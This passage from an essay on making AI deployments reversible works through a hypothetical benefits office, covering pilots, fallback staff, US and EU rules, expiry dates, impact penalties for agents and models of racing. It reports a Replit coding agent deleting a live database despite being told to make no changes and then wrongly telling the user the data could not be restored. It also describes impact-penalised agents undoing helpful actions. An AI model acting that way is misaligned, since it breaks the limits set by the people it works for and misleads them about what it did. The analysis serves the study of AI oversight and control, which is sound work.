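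A company can give the public access to a model in a day, but an institution needs much longer to reorganise its work around one. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects on society more than technical progress will.

Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing down can buy time to shape what a technology does, but they object when people treat keeping things as they are as a goal in itself. Their examples include resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers. In medicine, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years, so they think the next step is to ask how to make trials faster.

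If AI lets the director's office decide claims in three days, but the appeal panel can hear only 40 cases a month, a better model won't help the people waiting for an appeal. She might do more for them by hiring another panel member.

The essay announces a new research organisation and sets out its outlook, so it doesn't test the claim about pace. Other evidence mostly supports the claim. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that generative AI's effects on productivity and employment look modest in surveys and administrative data compared with those in experiments, and suggests that firms often have to change how they work before they get the full benefit. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of companies' use of ChatGPT, concludes that firms are still learning where AI belongs in their work.

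But these studies describe past models, and a more capable system may need less reorganisation around it. If next year's system can read the caseworkers' handwritten notes, the office won't have to type them up. The limit that Kapoor and colleagues describe could loosen as AI improves, at least for tasks where the main obstacle is preparing the work for the AI. It would loosen less where the obstacle is a law or a union agreement.

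*WhatsCode* (2025), an account of how WhatsApp introduced an AI coding system in three stages, also found that organisational factors mattered more than technical ones. Starting with compliance-related work led to better adoption than starting with low-risk uses, which goes against the usual advice to begin where mistakes matter least. The account comes from people describing their own project, and engineers' willingness to use a system doesn't prove that it was worth having. But the finding does suggest that staff may have little reason to care about very safe pilots.

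Direct comparisons of gradual and all-at-once adoption are hard to find. *Toward an AI-Powered Computational Testbed for Workforce Policy* (2026) points out that a company with three possible plans can carry out only one, and never sees how the others would have turned out. Researchers can compare plans by randomly assigning teams to them, but such experiments are expensive, and the firms willing to run them tend to be large. The paper proposes simulating employees with AI to narrow down the plans beforehand.

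Gradual adoption makes it easier to measure an AI system's effects. If a benefits office has six teams and can't train them all at once, the director can draw lots to decide which teams get the system first. For a few months, she can compare their results with those of the teams still waiting. An office that switches every team at once can only compare this year with last year, when the claims and the economy may have been different.

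### When a pilot misleads

The *Computational Testbed* paper cites a 95% failure rate for companies' AI pilots. That figure means little unless we know why the pilots ended, because a pilot that stops a company from buying a bad system has served its purpose. It is worse when a pilot's results are misleading and the company accepts them.

One cause is that the cases in the pilot differ from the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) describes a tool from the health-records company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The benefits office could make a similar mistake by running its pilot only on simple claims. Suppose the system gets 1% of simple claims wrong and 15% of complicated ones. If a fifth of all claims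 are complicated, its overall error rate will be 3.8%, almost four times what the pilot showed. Using volunteers causes the same problem, since the caseworkers who sign up are probably the ones who like computers.

People also try harder during a pilot. The supplier may send its best engineer, and a caseworker who knows the director will read the results may spend ten minutes checking each decision. She may have only two minutes once the system handles every claim. The director should therefore run part of the pilot with the staffing and checking time that the office can maintain permanently.

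A pilot can also make a system look worse than it is. Staff are slower while they learn, and an office that runs old and new processes side by side pays for both. If most of the benefit would come from reorganising the office, as the review of AI and jobs suggests, a pilot that leaves everything else unchanged won't show it.

Some harms are so rare that they may not appear in a pilot. Suppose a fault affects one claim in 2,000. A pilot of 1,000 claims has about a 61% chance of including no affected claims. If the office then decides 100,000 claims a year, the fault will affect about 50 people a year. The director can improve her chances of finding such faults by testing the system on unusual claims from the archive.

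Other harms appear only once the system decides many claims. When it decides only a few hundred, advisers have no reason to work out which phrases make approval more likely. Once it decides them all, advisers may start coaching claimants to use those phrases, which would put anyone without an adviser at a disadvantage. The appeal panel could handle a small rise in the rate of wrong refusals during a pilot, but the same rise might overwhelm it after full deployment. A bigger pilot would help only a little, so the office has to increase the system's share of claims in steps and stay able to reduce it again.

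These precautions matter only if someone is willing to stop. By the earlier figures, making claimants wait a year and then deploying regardless of what the pilot found is worse than deploying at once, even before counting the cost of the pilot.

The director can often tell beforehand whether a bad result would change anything. It probably won't if a minister has already announced the date of the national launch, or if the office has given its caseworkers notice. Tewari, like Adner and Levinthal, recommends setting the conditions for going ahead and for stopping before the project starts. The office also needs to decide who will check whether the system has met those conditions, and that person shouldn't work for the supplier or have a career that depends on the launch.

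## How can an AI deployment be designed to be undone?

The person who checks whether the AI system has met its conditions can stop it only if the benefits office can carry on without it. The office has to make most of the arrangements for this before the system decides its first claim, and nearly all of them cost money or slow the office down.

### Starting beside the old process

For the first three months, the office adds the AI system without removing anything. Caseworkers still decide every claim, and programmers still update the old software when the benefit rules change. The AI system reads the same claims and records what it would have decided. If the results are poor, the director can switch it off without affecting any claimant. She also gets her baseline for the caseworkers' accuracy.

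During these months the office pays for two ways of doing the same work, and claimants don't benefit yet. If it runs both for much longer, it risks adopting AI half-heartedly. Caseworkers who dislike the new system can keep using the old one, and the office won't see any benefit that depends on reorganising its work. The director should set an end date for running both, and then hand over one type of claim at a time.

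As the AI system takes over, she can dismantle the old process, starting with the parts the office could rebuild fastest. The letter templates can go early, since somebody could retype them in a week. The old software should stay longer, and the experienced caseworkers should stay longest.

### A fallback that people use

Suppose the office's 40 caseworkers used to decide 1,000 claims a week. Once AI decides most of them, the director keeps 12 caseworkers as a fallback. If she then withdraws the system, those 12 can decide 300 claims a week, and the queue will grow by 700 a week. If the office needs six months to recruit and train replacements, more than 18,000 people will be waiting by then. She can reduce the harm by listing beforehand which staff in other teams could go back to deciding claims, and whose claims should be decided first.

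The 12 caseworkers also need to practice making their own decisions, which they rarely do when approving the AI system's. The office could have them decide 300 randomly chosen claims a week without seeing the system's answers. A senior colleague could review the claims on which the caseworkers and the system disagreed. This would keep up the caseworkers' skills, give trainees ordinary claims to learn on and show how often the system is wrong. But the claimants selected would wait longer than everyone else, so the office might have to pay them provisionally. The office should also switch the system off for a day twice a year, which may reveal that the old software still has last year's payment rates or that nobody remembers its password.

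Salaries make this the most expensive precaution, and some agencies believe they can't afford even a weaker one. Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October 2026 that cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Rojas would let AI agents work unsupervised only with minimal privileges and continuous network monitoring. An official from Customs and Border Protection at the same event still wanted humans in the loop. Rojas was talking about supervision, not a fallback, but both need the same staff. An agency without enough staff to check an AI system probably doesn't have enough to replace it either, so it should give the system only work that could stop for a few months without hurting anyone.

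### Replaceable suppliers

The office can make the AI model easier to replace by storing its claims in a standard format and by owning the instructions and test cases it uses with the model. This helps the office keep more bargaining power and capture a larger share of future progress, the ρ in Tewari's model. But it gives up features that only one supplier offers, and its staff have to test every new model. Natalie Buda Smith of the Library of Congress, speaking at the same conference as Rojas, described AI as "more like a utility than a capital investment".

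The White House Office of Management and Budget already tells American federal agencies to buy AI roughly in this way, in its April 2025 memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025). The memorandum covers contracts from solicitations issued since the end of September 2025, and renewals of older contracts since then. Where applicable, agencies must include terms that keep the cost of switching suppliers from becoming prohibitive. Such terms can require the supplier to pass on its knowledge, make data and models portable, give the agency rights to code written under the contract and be open about prices. The memorandum also suggests favouring suppliers that don't demand a minimum spend.

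Other provisions help an agency undo a change without switching suppliers. Agencies must test the system on data they have chosen themselves and that the supplier shouldn't have access to. They are also encouraged to make the supplier return to the previous version if a new one performs badly. This would protect the benefits office from an update that misread wage slips, as long as the supplier still ran the older version.

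The memorandum doesn't apply to AI bought for national security systems, so it probably didn't help the Pentagon remove Claude from its classified networks. Its protections also mainly help agencies switch AI suppliers. A benefits office that had dismissed its caseworkers would have nobody to decide claims without the AI, even if its data were perfectly portable.

### Decisions that stay open

To correct a decision later, the office needs to keep the evidence the AI system was given, its version and instructions at the time, its answer and the name of anyone who approved it. Storing all this for every claim takes disk space and also creates a security risk, because medical reports and bank statements are valuable to thieves. The longer the office keeps these records, the more people a theft would expose.

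Keeping records only as long as the law requires may not be enough. The US National Archives explains in *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* that agencies may destroy some "intermediary" records they create while using AI once they have created the record that follows. If the office destroyed the AI system's summary of a medical report under this rule, it could be left with a refusal letter and no way to find out what went wrong. The director should keep the material at least until the deadline for appeals has passed, and for a few years longer if the system has faults that take time to surface.

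Records allow the office to correct a mistake, but the mistake can do harm before it is corrected. To prevent this, the office can delay the effects of its harshest decisions. Awards would take effect at once, while decisions to stop a payment or reclaim a debt would wait until the claimant has had a chance to appeal.

Suppose the AI system proposes to stop 1,000 people's payments in a month, each worth $800, and is wrong about 50 of them. If the office keeps paying everyone for another month, it spends $760,000 on the 950 people who no longer qualify, or $15,200 for each person it protects. If it keeps paying only the people who appeal, and 200 do, including all 50 who were wronged, the cost falls to $2,400 for each person protected. But some of those 50 will never open their letters, so the cheaper rule works only if somebody phones them.

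In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that officials had to offer people on welfare a hearing before ending their payments, because an eligible person with no other income would have nothing to live on while waiting for a later one. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the court did not require a hearing before ending disability benefits. It weighed the claimant's interest, the risk of error and the expense to the government, and noted that disability benefits don't depend on financial need. An AI system could shift that balance in either direction. It might make fewer mistakes than caseworkers, but it could also repeat one mistake in thousands of cases before the first hearing.

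Delay does not help a new claimant who is still waiting for her first payment. If the office holds back a mistaken refusal for a month, she goes that month without a payment. A caseworker should review her claim immediately, or the office should pay her something while it decides.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

A rule for withdrawing the system has to allow for chance. Suppose caseworkers get 4% of claims wrong, and the director decides to withdraw the AI system if it gets more than 6% wrong in a monthly sample of 200. A system exactly as accurate as the caseworkers would exceed that limit in about 6% of months, because some samples contain more hard claims, and would have about a 52% chance of exceeding it at least once in a year. The office would then withdraw good systems or, more likely, start ignoring the rule.

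She could instead treat the monthly limit as a signal to stop expanding the system and check another 800 claims. An equally accurate system would exceed 6% in the larger sample less than 1% of the time. A system that was wrong 8% of the time would exceed the monthly limit in about four months out of five. The extra check takes some weeks, and the system may be harming people in that time, so she should have a separate rule for severe faults. Under that rule, she would suspend the system if it mistakenly stopped payments to a whole group of people even once.

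The US government memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), requires agencies to "safely discontinue" any use of "high-impact" AI that doesn't comply with a set of minimum practices. AI is presumed to be high-impact if it is used as a principal basis for deciding claims for critical federal benefits, even if a person oversees the decision. The practices, mandatory since April 2026, include testing the AI before use, monitoring it, training its operators, and giving people a timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. A small, short pilot is exempt if the agency's chief AI officer has certified it and people can opt out where possible.

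The minimum practices don't include keeping staff who could take over the system's work, so an agency could meet all of them and still be unable to discontinue the system safely. Enforcement is also a weak point, given the gaps Brookings found in agencies' risk information.

The administration doesn't appear to have withdrawn either memorandum. The OECD's policy catalogue listed the purchasing memorandum in May 2026 as *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government (OMB Memorandum M-25-22)*. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that a Homeland Security directive that took effect in September 2026 follows the other memorandum's approach to sharing AI code.

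*Article 14* of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, requires suppliers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can ignore, override or reverse an output. They must also be able to halt the system "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar. For some biometric systems, nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

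A machine tool is usually safe when it is stopped. A benefits office that stopped would leave people without money, so it has to define a different safe state. After the director presses the stop button, the office could continue existing payments, stop sending refusals, and pass new claims to the fallback team.

Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, so the EU postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that they now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed fields, including access to essential services. For AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems in use before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended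 for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 either way. A European benefits office that installs a system early in 2027 could therefore run it for more than three years before the law required a stop button.

### Giving the system an expiry date

A withdrawal rule works only if somebody notices a problem and acts. With an expiry date, the AI system's authority to decide claims ends after, say, two years unless the director renews it. This helps when the people who would have to stop the system would rather not think about it, because the authority ends if they do nothing. The drawbacks are that staff have to spend time on reviews and the supplier may charge more because it can't count on a renewal.

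American states have tried making whole agencies expire by default. Colorado passed a general "sunset" law in 1976, under which agencies closed on set dates unless legislators renewed them, and about three dozen states adopted similar laws within a few years. By 1990, about a dozen had repealed or suspended them, as Richard Kearney reported in *Sunset: A Survey and Analysis of the State Experience*. The reviews took a lot of legislators' time and closed few important agencies. Texas has kept its law and has a permanent commission with its own staff to do the reviews. The state has abolished dozens of agencies since 1977, though most agencies reviewed survive with changes.

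The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 shows that a power with an expiry date can still become permanent or can be cut back. Congress set 16 of the law's surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. Section 215 kept an expiry date, and Congress renewed it repeatedly. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency had been using it to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. When the section came up for renewal again in 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection. The expiry date forced a vote, but the earlier votes had changed little because most of the public didn't know what the agency was doing.

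These cases suggest that an expiry date leads to a real review when independent people have time to do it and can see what has happened. The benefits office should therefore collect error rates and complaints from the start and give them to a reviewer outside the project. It also has to keep its caseworkers as a fallback until the expiry date, because without them the director will have to renew the system whatever the review finds.

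An expiry date is also useful for exceptions to the rules. Vought's memorandum M-25-21 lets an agency's chief AI officer waive a minimum practice, but the officer must certify every year that the waiver is still valid. The new Homeland Security directive lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its prohibitions. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Wilkinson that such a waiver has no expiry date and needs no independent review. The directive requires waivers to be consistent with government-wide policy, so the yearly check probably still applies to waivers of the minimum practices, but not to waivers of prohibitions that exist only in the directive.

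### Agents that avoid permanent changes

An AI agent doesn't only give answers. It takes actions, such as sending letters and changing records, and it may take hundreds before anyone looks. Researchers have tried to make agents prefer small and reversible changes by altering what they maximise:

score = reward − w × impact

The reward is what the agent earns for its task. Impact measures how much the agent has changed its environment compared with a baseline, and the weight w sets how much impact counts. The agent ignores side effects if w is zero and does nothing if w is very high.

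The choice of baseline can make such an agent behave very strangely. Suppose an agent in the benefits office earns 10 for paying a claimant who will otherwise lose her home on Friday. Whether she keeps her home counts as 4 points of impact. Elsewhere in the office, a caseworker is about to merge two duplicate files, which nobody can separate afterwards, and this also counts as 4 points. The agent could lock the files to stop her. With a weight of 2, its scores are:

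| Baseline | Pays the claimant | Pays, then cancels the payment | Lets the caseworker merge the files | Locks the files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The office as it was on Monday | 10 | 2 | −8 | 0 |
| What would have happened if the agent had never acted | 2 | 10 | 0 | −8 |
| What would happen if it did nothing from this step on | 2 | −6 | 0 | −8 |

If the baseline is Monday's office, the agent locks the files, because it treats any change as damage, even one that somebody else has a good reason to make. If the baseline is a week in which the agent never acted, it pays the claimant, collects its reward and then cancels the payment to return the world to the baseline, in which she loses her home. With the third baseline, cancelling the payment and locking the files both count as new changes, so the agent does neither.

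Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind described these failures in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (2018) and proposed the third baseline. In one of their simulations, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. When they compared the outcome with a world where the agent had never acted, the agent rescued the vase and then put it back on the belt.

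The third baseline also has a flaw. Suppose the agent turns off reminder letters for an hour while it corrects an address. Doing nothing would then leave them off, so the agent has no reason under the penalty to turn them back on. The table also shows that helpful actions are penalized. At a weight of 3, paying the claimant would score −2, so the agent would let her lose her home.

Krakovna and colleagues also had to define impact. They measured how easily an agent could still reach each possible state of the world:

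impact = average over all states of max(0, R₀ − R₁)

R₀ is how reachable a state would be from the baseline, and R₁ is how reachable it is now. Each equals γⁿ, where n is the number of steps needed to reach the state and γ is slightly less than 1. If the agent can't reach the state, the value is zero. If γ is 0.9, a state ten steps away has a reachability of 0.35. An action that makes a state slow to reach is therefore penalized less than one that makes it unreachable. This is close to Appelbaum's test for a treatment, since both depend on how many choices are left and how hard they would be to use.

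No one could list every possible state of a benefits office. Alexander Turner and colleagues used a shorter list in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020). They gave the agent a few extra goals that it wouldn't pursue, and measured how much an action changed its ability to achieve them:

impact = sum over the extra goals of |Q(action) − Q(doing nothing)|

Q measures how well the agent could achieve a goal after an action. Deleting the handwritten notes would make the agent worse at rechecking old claims. Giving itself an administrator's password would make it better at almost everything. The formula penalizes changes in Q in either direction, so it also discourages the agent from gathering power. Later that year, Turner and colleagues found that even one randomly generated extra goal could reduce side effects in a more complicated game world.

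Both measures count the options left to the agent, not those left to a claimant. An agent that wrongly refused a claim might lose none of its own options while the claimant lost her home. Designers could add goals that depend on her situation, but they would have to know beforehand what matters to her.

### Recognising a permanent step

Some researchers still support explicit penalties. Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) includes a version of Turner's measure among five separate goals. The measure ranks above the agent's assigned task but below obeying people, leaving the off switch alone and telling the truth. But developers of agents based on language models have mostly relied on training, permissions and requests for confirmation.

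In January 2025, OpenAI published test results for Operator, an early agent that used a web browser. Without safeguards, the agent made 13 errors in about 100 tasks. Users could have reversed 8 within minutes, but the other 5 were harder to undo or potentially serious, such as an email to the wrong person. OpenAI then trained the agent to ask before taking consequential steps. Across 607 test tasks, it asked in 92% of the cases where it should have, on average. At that rate, an agent that handled 1,000 consequential steps a week would take 80 without asking, and an institution would need another safeguard for those steps.

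Magentic-UI, an agent Microsoft researchers released in 2025, builds more of the decision about when to seek approval into the software. The developer can mark a type of action as always, sometimes or never needing approval, and a language model judges the uncertain cases. The benefits office could require approval for every refusal letter but not for anything the agent reads. If the agent asked for approval of everything, staff would soon click "yes" without looking.

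Agents can also be wrong about whether a step is permanent. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no changes. It then told him he couldn't restore the data, but he did. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, which would have protected the data however badly the agent judged the situation.

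Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, argues that when a digital action has consequences nobody can undo, such as a judge publishing a sentence, people should lead and AI should only support them. Li believes that AI systems, as optimisers, will commit too early because they ignore the value of keeping options open. This is true of a system that treats each decision as its last, but one that plans ahead can include the value of learning, as the director did when she worked out that waiting was worth 60. Irreversibility makes a second opinion more valuable, whether a caseworker or a machine gives the first, but it doesn't make the caseworker more accurate than the machine.

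In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to think and behave, Anthropic generally prefers good values and judgement to strict rules. It doesn't expect people to get everything right as AI becomes more powerful, but wants them to avoid mistakes they can't recover from. This is partly why it asks Claude not to undermine human oversight for now. Training may have given a model bad values without anyone noticing, and people can correct that only if the model lets them.

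The same document applies the idea to everyday work. When Claude is working alone on a long task, stopping to ask a question can waste a lot of time, so Anthropic wants it to look for ways to carry on, such as making its choices clear and easy to reverse. But a pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action. Anthropic also wants Claude to act like a newcomer who takes care not to casually break or remake what it finds, and urges extreme caution about giving AI systems kinds of power that people might be unable to take back.

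These are Anthropic's intentions for Claude, and they don't establish what it will do in a particular office. An agent that follows them would probably ask before deleting the notes on closed cases if it realised they were the only copy. The director can make sure the agent doesn't delete them by not giving it permission to.

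## When does urgency justify a step that cannot be undone?

Arranging a fallback, an expiry date and narrow permissions takes time, and somebody will tell the director that she doesn't have enough. She may hear that claimants are suffering while she plans, that the chance to deploy won't last, that a rival will act first, or that a danger is growing faster than she can study it. People often treat these four claims as one, but each needs different evidence. Even when one of them is true, she still has to ask whether the fast step must also be permanent.

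### People are harmed while we wait

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) makes an argument of this kind about all of humanity, asking when people should launch AI far more capable than themselves. Bostrom argues that holding back isn't safe either, because 170,000 people die every day. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left to live. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. If the only options are to launch now or never, a launch with a probability x of failure raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 exceeds 40, which means any x below about 97%. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would fall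 to 33%.

Bostrom then lets people choose the date. Waiting gives researchers time to make the AI safer, but people go on dying in the meantime. The delay that gives the longest average life is

(1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

Here p is the chance of catastrophe today, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rate is m₀ before the launch (1/40) and m₁ after a successful one (1/1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. The formula gives these delays:

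| Chance of catastrophe today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

Long delays are justified only when safety improves at a moderate rate. If it improves very slowly, waiting adds too little safety to outweigh the deaths that occur in the meantime, and if it improves very fast, a short wait is enough.

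In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety work goes fastest once researchers have the finished system but haven't yet released it. He therefore often favours getting to that point quickly and then pausing for a few months or years, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The benefits office would do something similar if it installed the AI system promptly and ran it on closed claims before letting it decide live ones.

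The model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only people alive now, so it gives no weight to the future generations that extinction would prevent. Bostrom acknowledges this in a preface to the forum version and advises readers not to fixate on the numbers. The mathematician Haggstrom reads the paper as a case for speeding up AI, and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. The result also depends heavily on how long people would live if the launch succeeded. At a 97% risk, launching superintelligence raises average life expectancy from 40 years to 42 but almost certainly kills everyone that day, and few people would accept that trade. Bostrom partly allows for this in versions where each extra year of life is worth a little less than the one before, which lengthens the optimal delays.

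An office deciding whether to move its claims to AI can count the harm from waiting as well as the harm from acting. The director needs to know how many people the delay harms each month and how many of them the move would help. Suppose 30 claimants a month lose their homes. If 20 of them would lose their homes even with a faster decision, because it wouldn't settle their disputes, the delay causes the other 10 losses.

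Urgency also varies from person to person. Bostrom argues that people who are old, ill or poor have more reason than others to want an early launch. In the benefits office, a claimant facing eviction can't wait two months as one with savings can. The director could send provisional payments this week to claimants facing eviction, without changing how the office decides anyone else's claim.

### When waiting is permanent

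Environmental economists have long studied decisions in which both acting and waiting can do irreversible harm. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, considers a government deciding when to cut pollution. Cutting it commits industry to spending it cannot recover, such as on filters for coal-burning power stations, which is a reason to wait and learn more. But pollution that builds up during the wait may stay for decades. Preventing that buildup is what Pindyck calls a "sunk benefit" of acting early, and it is a reason to act sooner.

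Pindyck works through an example in which stopping the pollution costs $4 billion. With moderate uncertainty about how the pollutant will build up, the government should act when the stock reaches 13 million tons if 2% of it disappears naturally each year, or 6.7 million tons if none does. Permanent damage therefore justifies acting much sooner. But greater uncertainty still favours waiting. When Pindyck makes the random swings in the stock four times as large, the two thresholds rise to about 26 million and 16 million tons.

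Uncertainty favours waiting in this model because mistakenly acting commits a government to all the policy's future costs, while mistakenly waiting another month adds only one month's pollution. Pindyck warns that he may have gone too far in assuming that none of the policy's costs are recoverable. The economist Charles Sims also writes that a policy's sunk costs often matter more than permanent environmental damage, but he re-examines this for cases where the damage has a tipping point and one more month can do far more harm than the month before.

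The benefits office is usually in the first situation. Another month's wait permanently harms some of that month's claimants, while dismissing the caseworkers affects every later year. But an office can have tipping points too. Suppose the only two caseworkers who understand disability claims retire in June. If the director, out of caution, waits until July to start testing the AI system, nobody will be able to tell her whether its disability decisions are right.

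A temporary wait can also become permanent without anyone choosing it. Bostrom describes how people may put off a launch each time the date arrives, much as a swimmer keeps delaying a plunge into cold water. This can happen even when everyone is rational, if the people in charge always belong to a group that can wait without much harm. A director who draws her salary during the wait belongs to such a group, so she should set a date for ending the wait, as she would for a pilot.

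### The opportunity will close

In *The Will to Believe* (1896), the philosopher William James imagined an invitation to join a North Pole expedition. Someone who turns down a unique opportunity, he wrote, "loses the prize as surely as if he tried and failed". But James thought a choice trivial if the opportunity wasn't unique, little was at stake, or the person could reverse the decision later. Anyone who tells the director to hurry because an opportunity is about to pass should therefore be able to show that it won't come back.

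She can work out how likely the loss must be to justify deploying immediately. In the earlier figures, deploying immediately with no way back was worth 38, and waiting a year to learn how well the system copes was worth 60. If the chance to deploy may vanish during the year, waiting is worth 60 multiplied by the probability that the chance survives. At a 20% risk of losing the chance, waiting is worth 48, which is still better than deploying immediately, but at a 50% risk it is worth only 30. Immediate deployment is better when the risk is above about 37%, because 60 × 0.63 is roughly 38.

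The risk of losing the chance to deploy and the harm of waiting together strengthen the case for acting now. If the first year's benefit were 20 instead of 10, because more claimants were in trouble, immediate deployment would be worth 48. The office should then deploy at once if the risk of losing the chance were above 20%.

Acting quickly is even easier to justify when the step can be undone. Even with a fairly high exit cost of 40, immediate deployment is worth 54 and is the better choice once the risk of losing the opportunity is above 10%. With an exit cost of 10, it is worth 66, and the director should deploy even if the opportunity is certain to last. A director who fears losing an opportunity therefore has a strong reason to take it in a form she can undo.

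She could also pay to keep the option of installing later, perhaps by reserving the supplier's installation team for next year. At a 50% risk, a firm reservation would raise the value of her best choice from 38 to 60, so it would be worth up to 22 to her. At a 20% risk, it would be worth up to 12. If the supplier refuses to sell a reservation at any price, she should ask why.

A discount that ends on Friday is different, because after Friday the office can still buy the system for more money. If the director's figures assume the full price, the discount would have to be worth more than 22 to make signing now the better choice. A budget that lapses in December may end the chance to buy, but the ministry that set the date may be able to move it. Since AI is improving quickly, an office that misses this year's system will often be able to buy a better one later.

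### A rival will act first

The US government has made the strongest official case that competition with rivals justifies hurrying. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, describes a race for global dominance in AI. It argues that slow adoption by large organisations is holding back AI's benefits, and calls for a "try-first" culture. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went further in his January 2026 AI strategy for the military, which told the Pentagon to accept that moving too slowly was riskier than using AI whose behaviour didn't fully match its users' intentions.

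A claim like this needs evidence that the rival is close, that coming second would be costly, and that hurrying would change who comes first. But even if all of that is true, the race itself may be a mistake for everyone in it. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players who could each deploy an extremely powerful AI system. If the system is safe, the first to deploy takes the whole prize. If it isn't, both suffer the same catastrophe, whoever deployed it. Their payoffs are:

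- leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- follower: −(1 − π)D

π is the chance that the system is safe, V is the prize, D is the damage that each player suffers in a catastrophe, and I is the cost of deploying. The catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. The player prefers to lead whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

In Tan's model, competition removes the value of waiting. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the system is safe, the prize is 30, deployment costs 10 and each player would lose 100 in a catastrophe. The leader can expect to lose 6 and the follower 20, so each would rather lead, even at an expected loss. If each player would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe, the leader could expect to lose 186 and the follower 200, and both would still race.

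But if neither player deploys, neither loses anything. Tan's result depends on assuming that the rival will deploy anyway, which he justifies by saying the race is already under way. If one player's restraint could persuade the other to hold back, the size of the catastrophe would matter again.

Fudenberg and Koh study that possibility in *Racing to Ruin* (2026). They quote the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who both said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. In the model, two firms keep improving a technology, and each improvement carries some risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. A firm that stops still earns profits from what it has already built. If another month's work would raise a firm's profits by 3% but bring a 5% chance of disaster, the firm would rather stop, provided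 that its rival stops too.

If each firm can immediately see the other stop, and each knows that the other is rational, both stop before the risk goes far beyond that point. If that information arrives slowly, a firm that stops may fall behind long before its rival notices, and both may race until disaster. They certainly will if each has too little confidence that the other is rational. Better monitoring mostly helps, but it can also tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) adds that an agreement to slow down is harder to keep when firms can hide their best systems for longer, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before anyone responds.

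Competition doesn't always make people hurry, either. Weeds (1999) found in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* that two firms considering rival research projects may both invest later than a single firm would. Tan notes that Weeds later compared such firms to marathon runners who keep pace with one another and put off the sprint.

Suppose the benefits office is competing with a neighbouring office for the supplier's only installation team. If the director signs first, her claimants get quick decisions a year earlier, and the neighbour's claimants get them a year later. She has a reason to hurry, but the public as a whole may gain nothing. The same is true of a hospital that rushes to advertise AI diagnosis and draws patients from the hospital across town. Hurrying benefits society only if it brings some good sooner, or if it matters to the public who wins. The winner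 may matter a great deal in a war, but much less when two county offices are competing to announce a new system first.

Racing leads firms to release AI systems too early, but Qi (2026) argues in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* that a compulsory waiting period would make AI less safe. In the model, a system gets safer the longer its developer works on it, and the first firm to release gets most of the market. The regulator makes each firm wait between announcing that its system is ready and releasing it, and the firm can't change the system during the wait. Qi concludes that firms would announce earlier by exactly the length of the wait, so the public would get less-finished systems on the same date as before. In Qi's example, a wait half as long as the original development time cuts the system's quality from about 0.32 to 0.17, where 1 is perfect.

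The proof doesn't support this conclusion. In Qi's formula, the wait reduces the leader's and the follower's profits by the same proportion, so neither firm has a new reason to announce early. They should finish the same systems as before and release them later. Qi calls the paper preliminary and accepts that a delay would improve safety if developers could keep working during it.

The problem Qi describes could still arise where something else fixes the release date. Suppose a minister has promised that the benefits office's AI system will start on 1 January, and the office adds a three-month review during which the supplier can't change anything. The supplier will have to hand over the system in October, with three months less to work on it. The office would do better to let the supplier fix what the review finds and to start using the system when it passes. This is close to the minimum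 quality standard that Qi prefers to a fixed wait.

### The threat itself moves fast

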